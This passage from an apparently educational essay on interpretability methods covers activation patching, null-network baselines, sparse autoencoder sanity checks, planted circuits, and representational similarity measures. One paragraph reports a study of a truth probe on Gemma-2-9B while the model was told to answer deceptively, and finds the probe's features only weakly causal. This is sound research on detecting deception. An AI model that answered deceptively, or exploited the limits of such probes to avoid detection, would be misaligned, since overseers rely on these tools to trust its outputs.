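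A more general worry is that interventions put networks into states they never normally reach. In the XOR network, patching h2 from the case where both inputs are on into a case where only one is on gives the hidden activations (1, 1). No input normally produces these activations or the resulting output of −1. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three popular methods produce such states. Some are harmless, because the difference doesn't affect later layers. Others can set off computations that never normally run, and may still produce the output the researcher expected. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising unnatural states while searching for directions to patch. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) takes the simpler approach of flagging patched activations that lie far from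 a sample of normal ones.

### Does experiment rescue the statistical reply?

Grant and colleagues say that even researchers who use principal components and similar methods often treat interventions as the deciding test. One could see this either as completing the statistical programme or as admitting that it failed.

Statistical analysis of a hidden layer can fail to show which units a network uses. For example, suppose two versions of the XOR network each have a duplicate of the second hidden unit. In one version, the original has an output weight of −2 and the duplicate a weight of 0. In the other, these weights are swapped. The two networks have the same activation matrix and the same output for every input, so no statistical analysis of those data can show which unit either network uses. Setting the duplicate's activation to zero would show this, as would looking at the output weights.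 In a deep network, the weights that matter are spread over many later layers, so researchers usually have to experiment.

Defenders can reply that statistics has always included experiments. Medical researchers run clinical trials when patient records alone cannot show whether a drug works, and they do not think this discredits statistics. Networks are also unusually good subjects for experiments because, as McGrath and colleagues point out, researchers know every connection and can repeat any intervention as often as they like. This is a good defence of studying networks as scientists study other complicated systems, but defenders who use it give up the stronger claim that describing hidden activity is enough. The reply is also unavailable to anyone who has a record of the activations but cannot run the network.

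Statistical description still helps researchers decide what to test. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B when the model had been told to answer factual questions deceptively. They broke the probe's direction into features using a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Only 12 of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe were also among the 100 to which the model's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive.

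When Tiwari and colleagues ablated features from both lists, between 13% and 27% of the answers changed, depending on how many features they removed. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The difference was smaller on statements not used in the ranking, at 12.2% against 8.5%. They also tried choosing features by both their activity and their alignment with the probe. Ablating these changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for features chosen by alignment alone, so the activation statistics had improved the selection, though ablation was needed to show this.

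## Do the tools give the right answer when it is already known?

Tiwari and colleagues used activation statistics to help choose which features of Gemma-2-9B to ablate. But nobody has a complete list of the features that model uses, so nobody can say how many the method missed. To measure such errors, researchers apply the same tools to systems they already understand, including untrained networks, a computer chip, and networks in which they planted a mechanism.

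### A dead salmon and 600 tests

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in its brain where the signal apparently predicted emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues that research on neural networks has similar problems, attributes the result to a failure to correct for multiple comparisons. A scanner divides the brain into many small volumes, and the researchers tested each as if it were the only one.

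A test at the 5% level gives a false positive in 5% of the cases where there is nothing to find. If a researcher takes 50 principal components from each of 12 layers and tests each one for correlation with a label, that makes 600 tests. Even if no component is related to the label, about 30 of the tests will look significant.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each correlation would then need a p-value of at most 0.05/600, or about 0.00008, and the chance of any false positive would be at most 5%. This test is so strict that it can miss weak but real effects. A milder remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings.

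*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the mistake on purpose, using a copy of BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and correlated the principal components of each layer with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant, though the researchers did not expect them to survive a correction.

They also trained a probe on the same random network, and it predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen. Correcting for multiple comparisons would not remove this result, because it isn't a fluke. Even a random network produces different activations for "wonderful" and "dreadful", so a probe with enough labelled examples can learn which words go with good reviews. The activations therefore contain information about sentiment even though the network has learned nothing about it.

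### Comparing a network with random copies of itself

The obvious check is to run the same analysis on null networks and see whether the trained network does better. If B is the number of null networks, the test is

p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

The extra 1 counts the trained network itself. If training had made no difference, it would be one more random network, equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If B is 100 and four null networks do at least as well as the trained one, p is 5/101, just under 0.05. If five do, p is 6/101, or 0.059, which is not significant. The test needs at least 20 null networks to get p below 0.05, because the smallest possible p is 1/20, or exactly 0.05, with 19 networks and 1/21, or 0.048, with 20.

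The researchers tried this test on three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks as the null. The first task was to predict sentiment from BERT's layers, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained network easily beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks, although the later layers came closer. The second task was to predict parts of speech, and only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

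The third task used place names and the language model Pythia-160M. Earlier work had found that a linear probe could predict a place's latitude and longitude from the model's activations, which suggested that the model had a map of the world. This time the null networks kept the trained word embeddings and had random weights only in the later layers. The raw embeddings already gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so training the later layers had certainly added something, but a large part of the map was already in the word embeddings. Rosenberg had similarly found in 1987 that English spelling alone produced most of NETtalk's map of the vowels.

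A layer can fail the test and still contain the information. The researchers caution that this is true of parts of speech, which the other layers of BERT do contain. Random layers contain them too, because much of the information comes with the words. The test measures what training added, and it might miss a small addition. The sentiment probes also used an average over each sentence, which loses the word order that a trained network could exploit.

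What the comparison shows also depends on the choice of null network. Randomising all the weights tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether training the later layers did. A researcher who reports only that a probe "beat the random baseline" hasn't said which of these was tested.

### Features in networks without knowledge

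*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) makes the same kind of comparison for the features that sparse autoencoders find. The researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each.

They scored the features with a common automatic method. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of what the feature responds to. It then receives other passages with some words marked, and uses the description to predict whether those words activated the feature. If its predictions are accurate, the feature counts as interpretable.

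On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The random versions of the smallest model scored lower than the trained version, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The scores had some meaning, because they fell almost to chance in a control where the same word got a new random embedding every time it appeared. Apparently, the method requires only that a network treat each word consistently.

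The features themselves differed between the random and trained networks. In one random network, a feature responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches or running shoes. A feature in the trained network responded to "development" and "authority" in passages about the economy. Heap and colleagues found that the number of different words activating each feature increased in the later layers of trained networks but not of random ones. They argue that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have found more in a trained network than in a random one, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more.

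Correcting for multiple comparisons would not have solved this problem either. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, looked for features associated with whether a film review was labelled positive or negative. The study tested the 512 most active of 32,768 features in one layer of Pythia-70M and controlled the false discovery rate. For each feature, Enkhbayar generated a "knockoff", an artificial feature with the same correlations to the other features but no connection of its own to the labels. A regression then predicted the labels from all 1,024 real and artificial features. A real feature's score, W, is the size of its regression weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.

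A feature that has nothing to do with sentiment is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of strongly negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are flukes. For a target of 10%, the method uses the lowest threshold t at which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

The threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed, so at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower, since 12/129 is 0.093 and 13/129 would be slightly too high. The guarantee is only approximate, because Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if the features followed a bell curve, but many features are zero for most inputs.

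Enkhbayar concludes that the other 383 features are noise or spurious correlations, but that doesn't follow. A feature for dates could be real without helping to predict whether a reviewer liked a film. The method also doesn't show that the network uses the 129 features, or even that it learned them. Random networks pass on information about words too, so the same procedure would probably select many features from one.

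### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

A random network can expose false positives, but it contains no learned mechanism for a method to find. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used a system whose mechanism is fully understood, the MOS 6502 microprocessor. This chip ran the Apple I, and a nearly identical one ran the Atari game console. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the adder. The adder is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead towards this explanation of how the chip works.

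"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" used a simulation that gave the state of all 3,510 of a chip's transistors at every moment, which is far better data than anyone has for a brain. The recordings covered the chip starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
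| Remove one transistor at a time | Some were necessary for only one game | They do simple jobs such as adding, which are not specific to a game |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few had a strong relationship | The examples have no direct connection with brightness |
| Spectral analysis of average activity in each region | Each region had its own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
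| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's (Granger causality) | Some correct links, such as from the registers to the accumulator | It also linked two independent parts of the decoder, and missed an effect of the accumulator on the registers |
| Reduce all activity to six components | Some matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

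Some of these results are misleading. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 made no difference. A neuroscientist might be tempted to say that one of the remaining transistors was "for" Donkey Kong. Other results, like the match with the clock, are correct but don't explain much. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer. The neuropsychologist correctly finds that those with no picture tend to have damaged video cards, but this doesn't explain how a video card works.

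Nanda and colleagues also found waves in the network that added numbers modulo 113, though over the possible inputs instead of over time, as in the spectral analysis. They then removed the waves and showed that the network's answers depended on them. Without a test like that, it can be hard to tell whether a spectrum comes from a mechanism or a by-product.

Jonas and Kording raise several objections to their own analogy. Brains are slower than chips, do much more in parallel, and evolved instead of being designed by a small team, so a method that fails on a chip might work on a brain. They reply that the chip should be easier to understand in most respects, because it is deterministic, has a few thousand parts of one kind, and allows any experiment. They admit that games are a poor choice of behaviour, because a game uses many functions of the chip at once. Removing transistors might have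 been more informative if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation. They also used the methods naively, without some of the more recent techniques.

The analogy with artificial networks has further problems. Donkey Kong differs from Space Invaders mostly in the program that the chip reads from memory, so nobody should expect to find the difference in the transistors. A trained network's abilities are in its weights, so they are a more reasonable place to look. Researchers can also give a network inputs that isolate one behaviour, such as two prompts that differ only in the name of a landmark. The study is good evidence that a list of correct measurements can fall well short of an explanation, but much weaker evidence that this will happen with neural networks.

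### Planted features

A closer test is to generate activations from known features and see whether a method recovers them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them at a time. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these sums, and set each one to use the correct number of features, both in total and at once. The data had exactly the form that sparse autoencoders assume, so the test favored them.

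When every direction was equally common, an autoencoder design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs accounted for about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost no true directions (BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200). In a more realistic version, where some directions were far more common than others, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well from the wrong features.

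Would the usual scores reveal such a failure in a real language model? To find out, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real activations while keeping one part of each autoencoder at or near random values. The partly random versions did almost as well:

| Score | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
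| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts by changing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These baselines are only partly random. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. That still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the main model used, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the autoencoder had room to learn a good deal. The comparison shows that the scores are easy to achieve, but not that fully trained autoencoders have learned nothing.

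Real features, unlike random directions, are also related to each other. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and gave them correlations and hierarchies, as when "golden retriever" implies "dog". None of the five designs they tested was perfect. Matryoshka recovered features best but was poor at reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit improved its reconstruction without learning the planted features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound, since a method that fails when all its assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model.

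Known answers can also be used to check the scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six scores from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for autoencoders on real models. At some settings, two of the scores fell during training, which would mean that the untrained autoencoder was better. At some settings, one of these two also tended to be lower for autoencoders that had recovered planted features more accurately. The most reliable of the six used 113 datasets, compared with five in an older version, but even this score had trouble separating variants of the same design.

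All the planted features so far were in artificial activations. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, instead trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 hidden units in each layer to be active at once, so each layer's output is exactly a sum of eight known directions. A sparse autoencoder with the right size and sparsity found directions whose average similarity to the true ones was 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. The closest of 8,192 random directions in this model's 256 dimensions would have a similarity of roughly 0.24 to a true direction.

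The autoencoder and the transcoder both found real structure, but neither recovered the units exactly. The transcoder did better because it uses the layer's input as well as its output, while an autoencoder uses only one activation matrix. The benefit of this extra information about the computation is relevant to the claim that hidden activity is only data.

### Planted circuits

An explanation has to find the right parts of a network and also say what they do. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers built to test this. To make each one, researchers write a short program, compile it into a transformer, and retrain the transformer so that its weights look more natural while each planted component still does the same job. In one network, a hidden layer marks each x, and an attention head averages the marks to calculate what fraction of the symbols so far are x's.

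*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 of these networks to test AI agents. The agents are told which components matter, 163 in all, and must write and run their own experiments to work out what each one does. They assign each component one of five roles, describe it in words, and say what the whole network is for. Two language models grade the written answers, and the lower grade counts.

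| Model | Correct role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Correct task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

An agent that always chose the most common role would be right 44% of the time, so 79% is respectable but less impressive than it first looks. The agents could also guess the task from examples of inputs and outputs without inspecting the network. The descriptions are the hardest to guess and have the lowest scores. According to Khan and colleagues, the stronger models usually formed reasonable hypotheses but had trouble testing them. For example, only 52% of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code succeeded. Newer models may well do better.

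The agents knew where the circuit was. Normally, researchers have to find it, and they judge a candidate by replacing all the signals from outside it with signals from another prompt, averages or zeros. If the model's output hardly changes, the candidate gets a high score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, checked whether this score is higher for the better of two circuits of equal size. They took ten planted circuits and four that people had identified in ordinary language models, and swapped some of the components for others. They counted a circuit as better if it reproduced the intact model's behaviour on new prompts more often than the other did.

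When the replacements came from other prompts, the score ranked the worse of two altered circuits higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of comparisons, depending on the planted network. Using zeros as replacements could be much less reliable. In one network, the score was wrong in 71.7% of the comparisons that involved the planted circuit, and on average the circuit it ranked higher matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the other.

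The likely reason is that the components inside the circuit receive signals they would never normally get, so the score partly measures how well they work with unfamiliar signals. Geng and colleagues reversed the wrong choice in 96 of 100 selected cases by restoring some of the normal signals. Their standard for the better circuit also relied on replacing signals with those from other prompts, so it is imperfect, but a gap of 61 points is too large to dismiss.

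### Faults of practice

A defender of the statistical approach could say that these faults lie in how researchers use the tools, and that ordinary statistics can correct them. Neuroscientists kept using brain scans after one appeared to show activity in a dead salmon. When many findings in psychology turned out to be false positives, psychologists began to use larger samples and register their analyses in advance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts much of this argument. It points out that many of the fixes so far, such as limits on the power of probes, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time.

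Some of the faults are easy to fix. Correcting for multiple comparisons guards against lucky correlations. Null networks catch many false claims that training produced a structure that was already in the input, and a researcher can often make one simply by randomising part of a trained network. If an explanation is too simple to fit the network, reporting the remaining error will show this.

Other faults would remain even after all of this. The microprocessor is deterministic, so a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong will stop it every time, and no significance test will rule out the finding. The mistake is in what the researcher concludes from it. In the test with 3,200 planted directions, three kinds of autoencoder failed even with clean data and the correct settings, because they were trained to reconstruct activations and could do that without learning the true features. *The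 Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* presents this as the deeper problem: several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well.

TopK found nearly all the directions when they were equally common, so better methods are possible. But the researchers could recognise the better method only because they had planted the directions themselves. Planted tests are also limited to mechanisms that people already know how to build, so a method that passed all of them could still miss other things a language model has learned.

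## Does the evidence pick out one description of a hidden layer?

Nobody planted the features in a real language model, so researchers have to judge a description in other ways, such as checking whether it also fits other networks trained on the same task. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found similar groups of letters and sounds in versions of NETtalk that performed equally well but had completely different weights and single-unit responses. If this were true of networks in general, it would greatly strengthen the statistical reply, because the clusters would describe something that every successful network shares, even though the weights and the roles of individual units differ between training runs.

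### Changing the axes

A researcher comparing two networks has to decide which differences to ignore, such as the order of the units. Swapping the two hidden units in the XOR network, along with their weights, swaps two columns of the activation matrix and changes nothing else.

A layer without a ReLU or any other nonlinear function has far more freedom. Suppose the weights W1 turn the input x into hidden activations, and the weights W2 turn those into the output. Let Q be any invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix, Q⁻¹, can undo its effect. Then

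W2·W1·x = (W2·Q⁻¹)·(Q·W1)·x

The network on the right has different hidden activations, which Q may have rotated, stretched or skewed, but both networks give the same output for any given input. Rosenberg's factor analysis of vowels similarly allowed more than one rotation, so he needed varimax to choose one.

A ReLU removes most of this freedom. It comes between the two sets of weights, so the trick works for every input only if applying Q before the ReLU has the same effect as applying it afterwards. This holds if Q reorders the units or multiplies a unit by a positive number, since max(0, 4z) equals 4·max(0, z). It fails if Q reverses a unit's sign, because that changes which values the ReLU sets to zero. Most rotations fail for the same reason. There is therefore more reason to treat single units as meaningful in a ReLU layer than in a linear one.

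### Two measures of similarity

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in 1992 that nobody could tell whether two networks represent things in the same way without first matching up their dimensions. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that matching is unnecessary. A researcher can measure the distance between every pair of inputs in one network's activation space, do the same for the other network, and correlate the two lists. Shifting or rotating the activations doesn't change the distances, and the correlation doesn't depend on their overall scale. The networks can have different numbers of units. Neuroscientists use much the same method, called representational similarity analysis (RSA).

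Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced a related measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis*, showed that the two methods become equivalent if RSA includes an extra centring step. For the linear version of CKA, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) gives the formula

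CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are the two networks' activation matrices for the same inputs, with each column's average subtracted. XᵀY has one entry for each pair of units, one from each network. The entry is the sum of the row-by-row products of the two units' columns. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The score is between 0 and 1.

The two XOR networks described earlier make a small example. One counts its inputs and the other compares them. Their centred activations are:

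| x1 | x2 | Counting, h1 | Counting, h2 | Comparing, h1 | Comparing, h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The entries of XᵀY are 0, 0, −0.25 and −0.25, so the numerator is 0.125. The two terms in the denominator are 2.56 and 1.12, so the score is 0.04. By this measure the networks have almost nothing in common, although they give the same answer to every input in the table.

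Two networks can also have identical hidden activations but compute different functions. If the counting network's second output weight is −1 instead of −2, the network computes "at least one input is on". Its hidden activations don't change, so the CKA between the two versions is 1.

CKA is also sensitive to some differences that don't affect a network's behaviour. Multiplying h2 by 4 and dividing its output weight by 4 leaves a ReLU network's behaviour unchanged, but the CKA score between the old and new versions is only 0.87. Kornblith and colleagues showed that a measure that ignores every invertible change of axes can't be meaningful when a layer has more units than there are inputs. A change of axes can then turn almost any set of activations into any other, so all networks would look equally similar.

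### Do trained networks converge?

Laakso and Cottrell tested their method on networks that classified colour samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the senses of different species. The correlations between distances were above 0.87 among networks that used the same code but started from different weights, and above 0.8 between three of the codes. Correlations with the fourth code, which numbered the samples in order, were somewhat lower.

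In a second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, the average correlation between networks with the same code was 0.934, but the correlation between the hidden layers and the input was only 0.232 for one code and 0.333 for the other. The shared structure was therefore not just a copy of the input, though most of NETtalk's vowel map may have been. But all the networks had to give the same five answers. Any hidden layer that gathers each colour into its own tight cluster will have a similar pattern of distances, so the task may have produced much of the agreement.

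In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a much bolder version of the idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the claim that different models' representations become more alike as the models grow and improve, even if some learn from images and others from text. The proposed reason is that they all approximate the same underlying reality.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can get higher similarity scores merely because they are larger. Wider layers appear more similar by chance. For example, two unrelated layers of 1,000 random units have a CKA of about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score.

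To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs so that they no longer corresponded to the other's, and recalculated the best match many times. This does a similar job to comparing a network with null networks. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, and s is the real score, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

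Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for another measure, which counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. They concluded that as models improve, they become more similar in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs are.

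*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the emphasis on neighbours and reports that relations between distant inputs also converge, though models agree much less on exact distances. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) finds that language models agree mainly in the layers before they reach a decision, where the CKA was 0.875, compared with 0.274 in the layers after it. Models may therefore encode a question in similar ways but produce the answer differently.

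### Elephants and easy features

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed how little a network's outputs restrict its hidden layer. They derived a formula for all the two-layer linear networks that perform a task as well as possible. Some of these networks had hidden activations that formed the shape of an elephant when plotted as points. They also altered a ReLU network that recognised handwritten digits until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, and it still classified every image in the training set the same way.

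Ordinary training doesn't produce such contrived hidden layers, and Braun and colleagues suggest a reason. When small random errors are added to all the weights, large hidden activations magnify the errors in the output weights, and large output weights magnify the errors in the hidden activations. The linear networks that best withstand such errors keep both small, and they all have the same table of similarities between inputs. Withstanding noise in the inputs, or doing well on new data, does not restrict the hidden layer in this way. If training generally favours small weights, as many researchers believe, this may be partly why networks converge on similar hidden layers. The resemblance between networks would then be real, but it would depend on how people train them as well as on the task.

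Similarity measures can also miss features that a network relies on. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments from 2024 in which a network was trained to output two features of its input. One was easy to calculate, needing only a weighted sum of the inputs, while the other was a complicated nonlinear function. The network learned both perfectly. In its last hidden layer, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%, even though the network used that layer in the same way to output both.

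The first few principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and hardly any sign of the hard one. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) was also misleading, since it showed the network as very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on the same set of hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features.

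This happens partly because networks learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. It also happens partly because a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several ways, as the two XOR networks do, and these need not resemble each other. So networks might appear to converge because they share the easiest features, even if other features matter just as much to what they do. Lampinen and colleagues also allow for a more optimistic possibility, that learning really does limit the representations a network can end up with. Interventions do not fully solve the problem, because researchers usually use the same statistical tools to choose what to intervene on.

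### How many explanations fit one network?

Even if networks converge, each might still have several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They first searched for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers with everything else removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", by deciding which of its activations count as 0 and which as 1. An interpretation was valid if the gates fitted together all the way to the output. The average circuit had about 536 valid interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

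Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for units that behave like its intermediate steps. They used activation patching to check that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both of the XOR algorithms they tried passed perfectly, and they found a total of 159 ways to match the two algorithms to the network.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two units per hidden layer to about 910,000 in networks with five. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Networks trained to compute several logic functions at once had fewer interpretations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

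These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues counted the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, but a network with spare units may run that algorithm in both. Also, the interpretations only had to predict whether a unit was on or off, and many of them might fail if they had to predict its exact activation. The finding that two different algorithms passed the test is harder to discount. Zhong and colleagues could at least tell the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm by examining the networks' scores.

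### Mappings that fit anything

Many researchers match an algorithm's variables to directions in a layer instead of to individual units, so they rotate the axes before looking for the variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, including highly nonlinear ones, any algorithm for a task perfectly fits any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. It also assumes that suitable activations in each layer could produce any output, and that the network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.

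If every input produces different activations, a sufficiently flexible mapping can identify the input from its activations and then calculate the value of any variable in any algorithm. After an intervention, the mapping can select activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The mapping performs all of the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to preserve enough information to identify the input.

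Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings on sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. The algorithm had a single variable, which recorded the order of the names. For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible mapping was almost perfectly accurate throughout training, even before the first step, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. A linear mapping was close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

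The flexible mapping did badly on names that were not in its own training data, so testing on new cases can expose at least some false explanations. Allowing only linear mappings also avoids the theorem, but the results then depend on the assumption that networks encode their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences sometimes encode variables nonlinearly. It adds that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. This supports the assumption only weakly, because most researchers have searched with linear methods.

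### Different circuits, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to worry less about the number of circuits. It studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model read six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five of the six again, and had to produce the sixth. The words were all common in some tests and all rarer in others. An automatic method searched for the connections that mattered and found 75 circuits across the models, word frequencies and repeated searches.

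Circuits for common and rare words had different connections. Many of these differences came from the search, since repeated searches with words of the same frequency also found different circuits. Different connections would usually suggest that the model handles the words differently, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most word groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between common and rare words also gave no sign of a different computation.

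A method that never finds differences would give the same result, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small networks to follow two different rules. Their tests detected the difference. They caution that they did not look for differences between positions in the text or between features within a component.

This confirms that a search can return many circuits in networks much larger than those of Méloux and colleagues. It also suggests that the circuits can be partial descriptions of the same mechanism. But it only concerns which connections matter, so two researchers could agree on the shared connections and still disagree about which algorithm those connections carry out, as the two algorithms for XOR show.

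### Does one account have to be right?

Researchers who write about "the circuit" for a task assume that there is only one. Méloux and colleagues point out that people also tend to feel they haven't understood something while incompatible explanations of it remain. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, so anyone who insists on a single explanation will need stricter standards. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states, with experiments to justify leaving anything out.

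In one sense, the full list of weights is the one correct description of a hidden layer. But any shorter description has to leave something out, and different people can leave out different things.

The other response is that several accounts are acceptable if they all make good predictions and help people control the network. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, with different basic quantities but identical predictions. Sometimes the accounts do not conflict. The first hidden unit of the original XOR network counts how many inputs are on. Describing it as an "or" gate is also correct but less detailed, because that description treats counts of 1 and 2 alike.

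The comparison with mechanics works only if the accounts agree in every case that matters. "It follows the road" and "it follows the grass" were equally good accounts of Pomerleau's steering network until the Humvee reached the bridge. So even people who accept several accounts need to find inputs for which the accounts lead to different predictions, and test the network on them.

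## What changes when the network is a large language model?

Pomerleau's network only had to steer, so it could go wrong in a limited number of ways. A language model accepts any text, and it uses the same weights to translate letters, write programs, compose poems and refuse to help with crimes. Nobody can list all the inputs for which two explanations of how such a model works might lead to different predictions.

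The hidden layers are also far larger. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, has 32 layers. The MLP in each layer has 14,336 hidden units, which language model researchers usually call neurons, for a total of 458,752. The residual stream has 4,096 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized open model from Google, has 62 layers and about 1.33 million neurons. Recording all of those neurons over a million tokens would produce an activation matrix with 1.3 trillion entries, and some open models are many times larger.

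Statisticians can handle a large table of activations, but its columns, one for each hidden unit, are harder to interpret. According to the standard theory of recent years, the columns do not correspond to the things the model represents, and the model represents more things than there are columns.

### More features than neurons

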